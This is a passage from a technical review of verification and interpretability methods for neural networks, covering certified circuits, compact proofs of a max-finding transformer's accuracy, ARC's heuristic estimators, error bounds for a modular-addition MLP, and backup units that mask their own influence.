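| Network | ε | δ | Size, zero | Size, mean | Size, certified | Passed, zero | Passed, mean | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
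| CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 715 |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 0.010 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 176 |

On the digits, the certified circuits are smaller than the others. This is to be expected, because values from nearly identical images disturb the network less than zeros or means do. With ε = 0.005, the certified circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons, and 87 per cent of the zero-ablation circuits and 93 per cent of the mean-ablation circuits passed. With ε = 0.050, the certified circuits grew to 23.2 neurons, and only 1.2 per cent of each of the other two kinds passed.

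The CIFAR-10 results are the least informative. All three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, and the pass rates leave out the 31 per cent of cases in which a check timed out. The true pass rate for zero ablation could be from 32 to 63 per cent, depending on how those cases would have turned out.

### Larger networks and transformers

The digit network has 10,479 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, but argue that their method will reach larger networks as verifiers improve. They built it on a leading verifier and tested it on standard benchmarks, so they can adopt improvements directly. They also note that verifiers already handle image networks with a million parameters. Researchers compare the scalability and speed of verifiers in an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen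 and colleagues (2026) describe the latest one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that work of this kind uses small models because proofs are difficult to scale to modern transformers.

The main obstacle to certifying circuits in GPT-2 small is proving a useful bound for a network of that size in even one query. The number of queries is a smaller problem, since a pass over the model's 156 attention heads and MLP layers would take about two hours at 45 seconds per query. Language also has no obvious counterpart to a small change in every pixel. A small box around the vectors that represent a sentence contains no other sentence, so a certificate over that box would not cover even a paraphrase.

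*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets further with a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only by changing the model. Somani replaced the attention and activation functions with piecewise-linear ones and removed the normalization steps, which together raised the prediction loss from 3.13 to 3.21. He then replaced the attention heads he wanted to keep with small symbolic programs, and adjusted only parameters in those programs.

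The result was a circuit with three connections that determines whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. Somani proved that it is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For the related task of choosing a closing bracket, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

The only continuous region in this proof is a small box around the final activations, just before the model computes its logits. Only a linear map remains after that point, so the exact worst case can be computed with the formula for a linear function over a box, without any search. This part of the proof doesn't cover changes to the input text. Somani states explicitly that the proof verifies the modified model, not the original.

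### Certifying the choice of circuit

A circuit can also be unreliable because it depends on which examples the researcher used. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by certifying the search procedure against edits to the dataset, meaning added, deleted or replaced examples. The certificate does not bound the difference between the circuit's outputs and the network's.

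Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It runs the algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability p, and counts how often each component ends up in the circuit. A component enters the certified circuit if its share of these votes is reliably above a threshold τ. If its share is reliably below 1 − τ, the component is certified as outside the circuit, and in between the method abstains and leaves it out. The number of edits that the certificate covers is

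r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

An edit can affect a run only if the run keeps the edited example. With r edits, a run keeps none of them with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula. With the settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit can lower the share by at most 0.4, to about 0.55. Two edits can lower it by up to 0.64, which could take it below one half, so the certificate covers only one edit.

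Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after any r edits, but this argument proves only that the majority vote for each certified component stays the same. A component whose share of votes falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still has a majority but is below the threshold, so a new run would leave it out.

The method is fast and works on much larger networks than a verifier can handle. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, the 1,000 runs reuse the scores for each image, so they take 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 for a single run. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the greater-than task contain 1 per cent of the connections, compared with 4 per cent for the underlying algorithm, and perform the task equally well. One certificate for that task covers 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. It uses p = 0.99, so each run keeps only one prompt on average.

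The ResNet-101 results show that this guarantee is very different from a bound on the output difference. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network 7 per cent. The circuit and the network therefore gave different answers on at least 87 per cent of these images. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept and drop misleading cues, such as the wrists that often appear next to digital watches. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a network that answered "digital watch" to every image would score 100 per cent for watches.

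## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest number

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about that network much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer finds the largest of several numbers. They used this explanation to prove bounds on the transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs. The shorter proofs do this by bounding how much the unexplained parts of the transformer can change its output.

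### The task and the model

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such sequences. The model has a single attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences. The copies averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all sequences.

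The head gives each of the four numbers an attention score, exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to 1. It then uses these results as weights to average the numbers' contributions to the logits. The last number also contributes to the logits through a direct path that bypasses the head.

In the trained copies, the attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in number. The head therefore gives 41 about 3.4 (e^1.236) times as much attention as 40. It then raises the logit of whichever number it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest logit. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

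### Proofs as computations

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved by hand, that a certain program never returns a number above the accuracy of the model whose weights it receives. The second is the record of running that program on one trained copy. If the program returns 0.70, the copy is right on at least 70 per cent of sequences. The record is far longer than the theorem, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length. (The proofs assume exact arithmetic, as most verifiers do.)

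The brute-force program takes about 2⁴⁷ operations to run the model on every sequence and return its exact accuracy. At the other extreme, a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the theorem but proves nothing useful.

An intermediate proof, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. They prove that if the model is right whenever a sequence contains only its largest number, its last number and copies of one other number, then it is also right on sequences that mix those other numbers. The program therefore needs to check about 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, and it assumes the least favourable order for each.

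### The worst the remainder can do

The shorter proofs avoid checking even the 64³ combinations. They split the table of attention scores into a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, and a remainder. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, and the next strongest has a strength of 15. The program then replaces the remainder with whatever values within its bounds would make the model perform worst, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation also replace the unexplained part, but with values chosen regardless of how much they worsen performance.

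Here is a simplified version with round numbers close to those in that copy. Suppose the three smaller numbers are all at least 4 below the largest. The simple pattern gives the largest number a lead of at least 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 in attention score. If the remainder can reduce this lead by at most 1, the lead is still at least 3.8. Each smaller number then gets at most e^−3.8, or 2.2 per cent, as much attention as the largest, so the largest gets at least 93.7 per cent of the total.

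If the model attended only to the largest number, that number's logit would be at least 7 above any other, so 93.7 per cent of the attention contributes at least 6.6 to its lead. Attending only to smaller numbers could favour a wrong answer by up to 43, so the other 6.3 per cent reduces that lead by at most 2.7. If the direct path and the order of the numbers can favour a wrong answer by at most 2, the right answer still leads by at least 6.6 − 2.7 − 2 = 1.9, and the model is right on every sequence of this kind.

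If the smaller numbers are only 3 below the largest, the same calculation gives −4.1. The proof must then count the sequence as an error, although the model may well answer it correctly. The gap is at least 4 in (61/64)⁴ of sequences, counting repeats of the largest number as part of the maximum, so this simplified proof would certify an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. The real program repeats the calculation for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, and uses a suitable gap for each.

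### Cost and accuracy of the proofs

Besides the brute-force and cubic proofs, Gross and colleagues tested 100 shorter strategies. These combine ten ways of bounding the attention remainder, five ways of bounding the direct path and a choice of whether to separate out averages first. The table gives a selection, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two and accuracy averaged over the 151 copies:

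| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Shorter, with remainders computed in full | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Cheaper bound on the attention remainder | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Cheaper bounds on attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Cheapest bounds on attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

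The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and proves an accuracy less than 5 percentage points lower. Going from 2²⁵ to 2²¹ operations is only a 16-fold reduction, but it lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. The bounds in the last three rows are quicker to compute, but they hardly reduce the total number of operations at this size, because the program still has to multiply out the matrices that copy the attended number to the output. Gross and colleagues found no faster way to do that multiplication.

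Separating out averages doubles the proved accuracy in the table because it lets terms cancel. Suppose one term equals k and another equals −k, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10, the same error as in interval subtraction. If we first move k from one term to the other, both terms become 0 and the bound is exact.

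The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. With twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

Random tests are an easier way to estimate the average accuracy, but a proof avoids the risk of a misleading sample. The proof also certifies groups of sequences separately, so we can reweight the groups to bound the accuracy for a different distribution of inputs.

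### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that the length of a proof and the accuracy it certifies together measure how well we understand a model. Assuming the explanation holds, they count the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour. Brute force needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs need 2¹² or 2¹³.

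For proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation tends to give a better bound. In one group of proofs, the strength of the simple attention pattern relative to the next one accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in proved accuracy between copies of the transformer. Across all the proofs, however, using more of the explanation gives lower bounds on accuracy, because every simplification discards something.

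Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks that do modular addition and networks that combine permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare rival explanations of how a network combines permutations. The network receives two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. An earlier explanation was that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike. Wu and colleagues found more structure in the neurons' weights, which come from small sets of vectors that each rearrangement only reorders.

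For each explanation, they wrote a program that builds an idealized network. For every pair of inputs, the program bounds the right answer's lead in the idealized network and how much the real network's differences from it could reduce that lead. If the lead is larger than the possible reduction, the real network must be right. Under the new explanation, the idealized network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to check all 14,400 pairs.

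The older explanation gave no lower bound on accuracy above zero for any of the 100 trained networks. The new one gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and close to zero for about half. Proofs using the new explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation, which accounts for many of the low bounds. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

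Earlier researchers had supported the older explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation cannot hold, and the results again seemed to support it, so the interventions were weak evidence. The bound of zero is also weak evidence against the older explanation, because the people who translated it into a proof had proposed the new one, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of interpretability results because they assess both accuracy and simplicity.

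### Compounding noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that worst-case errors grow when a network combines them. The attention remainder in the number-finding model is a product of four matrices with no obvious pattern, and the proof must bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product. In the closely studied copy, the true maximum is 1.85. Multiplying the matrices in two groups and bounding the product of the groups gives 5.67, while bounding all the multiplications without carrying any of them out gives 97.06. On this scale, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so a difference of 97 could cancel the advantage of a number about 14 larger.

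The bound grows quickly because it must cover the case where no terms cancel. The model's internal vectors have 32 entries, so each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel and the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7. If nothing is known about their signs, the proof has to allow for 32. A product of four matrices takes three multiplications, so the typical size is 5.7³, or about 181, and the worst case is 32³ = 32,768. The worst case is 181 times too large even though every term has the right size. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, each multiplication would increase the overestimate by a factor of about 28 instead of 5.7.

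The remainder isn't completely random. When Gross and colleagues filled the four matrices with random values of similar sizes, the maximum averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real 1.85. They suspect that errors are larger for larger numbers, where the gap below the maximum is usually wider in the training data. Still, 1.85 is much closer to the random result than to the proved bound of 97. Slides from a 2024 talk at the Topos Institute list three possible remedies: fine-tuning the model, sampling, and replacing proofs with heuristic arguments.

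### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, prefers heuristic arguments. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but one in ten is the obvious estimate. ARC proposes treating parts of a network as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revising the estimate.

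Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) estimates the average probability that a model of the same design gives to the right answer when finding the largest of ten different numbers. The estimator follows the distribution of each quantity through the model, storing it as ten representative values, and treats quantities as independent when the model combines them. This takes about three seconds. The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value 0.99990, whereas the cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 91.4 per cent for ten-number models.

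This match is only weak evidence that the estimation method is accurate, since guessing 1 would have been wrong by only 0.0001. A better test used 100 copies of the model with random noise added to their weights. The estimates for these copies were 2.5 percentage points too high on average. That may be accurate enough for many purposes, but a proved lower bound can never exceed the true accuracy.

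Without a proof, we need another way to judge an explanation. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds up how many arbitrary facts the explanation uses and how surprising the behaviour remains once we know them, both measured in bits. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they have the same unit, so we can rank explanations by their total.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each case has an even chance of being TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25. One half of the circuit also computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking this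 takes another 22 bits, one for each matching pair of gates or gate inputs, and leaves no surprise, so the total falls to 23.

Wu has not done this accounting for the number-finding model, and suspects that the estimator uses more bits than a good explanation should.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* proposes that, for any network design, there should be an estimator that uses the network's structure and does at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Averaging n random outputs gives an expected squared error of Var/n, where Var is the variance of the output, so the estimator's error should be no larger than that in the time it takes to run the network n times. The estimator may test inputs, but it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

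Such an estimator could help with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate this from a few million samples of each condition, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, so a proof that used only the three separate probabilities could not give an upper bound below 10⁻⁶. ARC responds that such a correlation would have a cause in the network's structure, and that a thorough search could find it. The reliability of the estimate therefore depends on that search.

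Progress on trained networks has been slow. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC explained an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with roughly 40 bits of surprise. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters that is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It found neurons in the larger network that track the largest number so far, but could not use this finding to produce an accuracy estimate competitive with sampling.

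The results are better for networks with random weights. In 2026, a researcher at ARC described an algorithm that estimates the average output of a random multilayer perceptron more efficiently than sampling, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Training adds structure that these methods do not account for, so the estimator must be given a description of that structure. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate.

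## Replacing an MLP that does modular addition with an integral

The transformer that finds the largest number has no MLP layer, so the proofs about it did not have to handle ReLU units. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study a transformer whose MLP layer does most of the computation. They replace each group of neurons in that layer with a cosine formula and prove a bound on the error that holds for every input. This substitute comes from working out what the neurons compute, unlike a fitted constant, an affine function or a trained transcoder.

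### The model and the pizza algorithm

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, trained to do addition modulo 59. It receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Its attention weights are constant at ½ for each number, so the heads can only average information about the two numbers. After training on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs, the network gets every possible pair right.

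Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, worked out the algorithm that such networks use. The network places the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle ka. Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Averaging the points for a and b gives their midpoint:

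½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a clock face, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 5 and of 2 and 4 both lie towards 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11, whose sum is also 6 modulo 12, lies towards 9, on the same line. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is on, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

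The MLP layer must treat the two ends of a line alike. It does so by doubling the midpoint's angle, because two opposite directions differ by half a turn, which doubles to a full turn. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The score for an answer c is highest when c is the correct sum. One frequency is not enough to separate the answers reliably. At frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high scores 99.4 per cent as much as the correct one, because 12 × 5 = 60 is only one step more than a full turn. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer scores −0.99 times as much as the correct one, so adding the two scores rules it out.

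The first factor is the algorithm's weakness. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and every answer gets a score near zero. When Zhong and colleagues left a similar network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. The "clock" algorithm, which other researchers had described earlier, avoids this problem by adding the angles themselves. Its score, cos(k(a + b − c)), doesn't have the first factor, but the algorithm has to multiply its inputs together.

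### Each neuron as a rectangle

Zhong and colleagues had checked numerically that the MLP layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues studied how ReLU units do this and found three regularities in the weights. First, almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency, which for most neurons explains over 96 per cent of the variance in the input and over 98 per cent of the variance in the output weights. Second, both follow a cosine, with phase φᵢ for the input and very close to 2φᵢ for the output. Third, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 neurons.

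Up to a constant, the input to neuron i is

½(cos(ka + φᵢ) + cos(kb + φᵢ)) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so we can take its absolute value outside the ReLU. The group then adds this to the logit of c:

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · Σ wᵢ · ReLU(σ·cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

The weight wᵢ combines the strengths of the neuron's input and output connections, and σ is the sign of cos(k(a − b)/2). Each term of the sum is the area of a rectangle whose width is wᵢ and whose height is the rest of the term. Many narrow rectangles side by side approximate the area under a curve, so the sum is close to an integral over φ from −π to π.

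To evaluate the integral, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ and δ = k(a + b − c). The curve repeats after a full turn, so this shift doesn't affect the limits. For σ = 1, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − δ) dθ

We can expand cos(2θ − δ) as cos 2θ · cos δ + sin 2θ · sin δ. The sine term contributes nothing, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. Since cos θ is positive only between −π/2 and π/2, what remains is cos δ times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range, which is 2/3. Shifting θ by half a turn gives the same result for σ = −1. The substitute for the sum is therefore

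(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

multiplied by a constant for the group's overall strength. With the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| in front, this is the pizza score.

The calculation also explains the doubled phases. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave creates a component with twice the frequency. When the output weights have doubled phases, this component adds up across the neurons and the other components cancel, so four cosine terms can replace 512 neurons.

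### A bound that does not depend on the input

The integral is exact only for infinitely many neurons, so Yip and colleagues bound the error of using a finite number. They first write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The linear half integrates to zero, because it multiplies cosines of two different frequencies. The absolute-value half therefore produces the whole result, and its curve, without the factor of ½, is

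h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ)

The area under this curve is (4/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)), and the curve is never steeper than 2. If A and B are the angles inside the two cosines, the steepness is at most |sin A · cos B| + 2·|cos A · sin B|. This is at most 2·(|sin A · cos B| + |cos A · sin B|), and the sum in parentheses is at most 1 because it equals the sine of some angle.

Next, they scale the widths to add up to 2π, sort the neurons by phase and lay the rectangles side by side in that order. Suppose rectangle i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ and has height h(φᵢ). At a point x, the curve differs from that height by at most 2·|x − φᵢ|. If φᵢ lies within the rectangle, adding this up from one side to the other gives an error of at most

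(vᵢ − φᵢ)² + (vᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ)²

If φᵢ lies outside, the limit is the difference between the two squares instead of their sum. The paper swaps these two cases. A rectangle of width 0.054 centred on its phase has an error of at most 0.0015. If its centre is 0.1 away from the phase, the limit is 0.0108, about seven times as much. A centre can easily be this far off, because a rectangle's position depends on the widths of all the rectangles before it.

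The output phases ψᵢ are also not exactly 2φᵢ. A cosine never changes by more than its angle does, so this difference adds at most the sum of wᵢ·|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| to the error, where the wᵢ are the scaled widths.

Neither part of the bound depends on a, b or c. Changing the input can move the curve sideways or change its shape, but cannot make it steeper than 2, so one calculation covers every input. Once the neurons are sorted, this calculation takes a fixed number of steps per neuron. Computing the neurons' inputs for every pair would alone take about 228 million multiplications (3,481 pairs × 512 neurons × 128 numbers in each internal vector). If a shorter proof indicates better understanding, this is a large gain, although the calculation takes the phases and widths as given.

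Yip and colleagues also tighten the bound by moving all the phases into the same half of the circle, which they can do because h repeats every half turn. This interleaves the rectangles and halves their widths. At frequency 12, it lowers the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59.

### The gap between the proof and the actual error

The last two columns of the table divide the error by 0.85, the average size of (4/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)). Yip and colleagues' naive baseline, which replaces the absolute-value half with zero, also has an average error of 0.85.

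| Frequency | Part of bound due to phase mismatch | Total proved bound | Proved relative bound | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The researchers found the actual errors by trying every input. The proved bounds are roughly 10 to 16 times as large, mainly because the proof adds up the errors of all the rectangles as if none cancelled. A rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is usually too low on the other, so its errors tend to cancel, and errors in different parts of the curve cancel too. If 116 equal rectangles were perfectly centred on evenly spaced phases, the true error would be below 0.001, but the slope argument would still give a bound of 0.17. The same worst-case addition caused the compounding noise in the number-finding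 transformer.

Yip and colleagues say the gap exists because they do not fully understand the numerical integration. They would like to centre every rectangle on its phase and track where rectangles overlap or leave gaps, since an overlap partly cancels a neighbouring gap. They do not know an efficient way to calculate this, and their attempts to allow for uneven density gave bounds that were too crude.

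Comparing the bounds with the baseline of 0.85 makes them look weaker than they are, because the bounds are worst cases and the baseline is an average. Replacing the absolute-value half with zero can cause an error of up to 4/3, when c is the right answer, and the proved bounds are only 30 to 44 per cent of that. But the bounds depend on splitting the ReLU. For the whole ReLU at frequency 12, the bound is 0.55 and the average size of the integral is only 0.42, so without the split the bound fails the researchers' own test.

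The researchers repeated the analysis on 151 networks, including the first, trained from different random starting points. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, except for neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100 networks, only 78 had closely matching doubled phases at all their frequencies, and only 54 had roughly even spacing by the researchers' criterion.

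The 100 networks contain 358 groups of neurons, one for each frequency in each network. In 295 of the groups, the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median proved bound for these groups was 0.40, or 47 per cent of the naive bound of 0.85, and 99 per cent of the proved bounds were below the naive one. This is good evidence that the integral describes more than a single atypical network. But Yip and colleagues chose these groups because the integral fitted them well, so the median does not describe all 151 networks.

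### From one frequency to the final answer

The theorem bounds the error in each frequency's contribution to the logits, not the number of wrong answers. To prove that the network is right, we would have to show that the right answer's lead under the substitutes exceeds any possible error in that lead, as Wu and colleagues did for networks that combine permutations.

For example, when a = b, |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is 1 at every frequency. If the four groups are also equally strong, the rival with the highest logit is 19 away from the right answer, and its logit is 2.8 lower. The four bounds in the table add up to 1.86. If each of the two logits could be wrong by that much, the lead could shrink by 3.7, and the proof would fail. But the two errors partly cancel, so bounding the error in the difference between the logits limits the reduction to 1.8, and the right answer stays ahead of this rival.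 A full proof would have to repeat the comparison for every rival and every value of a − b, including those for which some of the cosine factors are close to zero.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) proves an exact result for an idealized network whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, with every frequency equally represented and the phases perfectly balanced. In this network, all logits are equal except those for the correct sum and for twice each input. For addition modulo 23 with two different inputs, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the correct sum, 4.75 for each doubled input and −1 for every other answer. This establishes the network's final answer for every pair of inputs, but a trained ReLU network with four frequencies meets none of the proof's assumptions exactly.

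The bound by Yip and colleagues also leaves out several parts of the trained network, including the linear half of the ReLU, the biases, the path that bypasses the MLP layer and the smaller frequencies in each neuron. The bypass explains less than 3 per cent of the variance in the logits in most of the networks, but the smaller frequencies matter more.

### What the secondary frequencies do

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the network's logits, and the pizza formula explained 86 per cent. If the account so far were complete, the pizza formula should have fit better. It did when they kept only the contribution from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, where the pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the clock formula 85 per cent. So the integral correctly described the absolute-value half, and something in the linear half made the total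 fit the clock formula better.

The cause is the second-largest frequency in each neuron's input, which is almost always twice the main one. Neurons with a main frequency of 12 also respond at 24, and those at 22 also respond at 15. (Doubling 22 gives 44, and cosines at frequencies 44 and 59 − 44 = 15 have the same values at whole numbers.) The secondary phase is close to 2φᵢ + π. If the secondary component has strength β, it adds this to the neuron's input:

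β · cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b) + 2φᵢ + π)

This has the same doubled phase as the output weights, so it no longer averages out in the linear half. Multiplying half of it by cos(kc + 2φ) and integrating gives

−(π/2) · β · cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza score is zero, but cos(k(a − b)) is −1, so the secondary frequency raises the right answer's score. When a = b, the secondary frequency lowers the right answer's score, but the pizza score is at its highest.

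Suppose the pizza part has a strength of 4 and the secondary part a strength of 1. The pizza part alone gives the right answer a score that ranges from 0 when a and b are opposite to 4 when they are equal. Adding the secondary part narrows the range to between 1 and 3. The score therefore depends much less on a − b, which is why it resembles the clock score.

The error bound could not have revealed this mechanism because it covers only the absolute-value half and treats each neuron as having a single frequency. The bound can therefore be correct even though the description is incomplete. The mechanism is also common, since the second-largest frequency was double the main one in about 84 per cent of neurons across the 151 networks.

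Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles at doubled frequencies and suggested that they compensate for nearly opposite pairs. They concluded that these circles play no significant role in the final predictions, because removing them lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. That is a fair description of the average, but about ten of the 3,481 input pairs still depend on the extra circles.

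He and colleagues provide further evidence that the absolute-value half can do the task alone. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found the same doubled, evenly spread phases. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100 per cent, while replacing ReLU with a linear function reduced it to 4.1 per cent, about the level of random guessing. So the linear half isn't needed for the right answer in that network, although it makes the right answer's lead more even in the network that Yip and colleagues studied.

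The result also bears on whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of each algorithm. In both networks, the inputs to the MLP neurons of a given frequency formed the same filled disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. They conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally. The secondary frequencies can give a pizza network clock-like logits, so a formula that fits the logits well is weak evidence about how the network computes them.

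Yip and colleagues derive a more general integral that includes the secondary frequencies, but they do not prove an error bound for it. They expect parts of their method could help with other MLP layers, even those with no closed formula, though they describe the work as highly labour-intensive and say practical use would require tools to automate it.

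## Components that look unimportant because others can take over

A maximal influence of zero does not prove that a component does no work. Take the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where the units a and b both copy the input x, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 0 for x = 0 and 1 for x = 1. If we replace a with zero, the output for x = 1 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1), which is still 1, and the output for x = 0 stays at 0. The same holds for b. Each unit therefore has a maximal influence of exactly zero, and testing the two inputs proves it. But if we replace both units, the output is 0 for both inputs, a change of 1.

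Zero is the correct value here, so a better estimate or tighter bound would not reveal a's influence, but a different input domain or substitute would. If x can take any value from 0 to 1, removing a changes the output by 0.5 at x = 0.5, because the remaining copy alone cannot bring the output up to 1. If we keep the two inputs but patch a with its value from the other input, running x = 0 with a = 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

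Neither change would expose a unit that is inactive until another one fails. Suppose that P copies a nonnegative input x, that a backup unit computes B = ReLU(x − P), and that y = P + B. B is normally zero on every input, so y = x. Setting B to zero or patching in its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and its maximal influence is zero even when x ranges over a continuous region. But if P is set to zero, B becomes equal to x and the output stays the same, so B can do the whole task without P.

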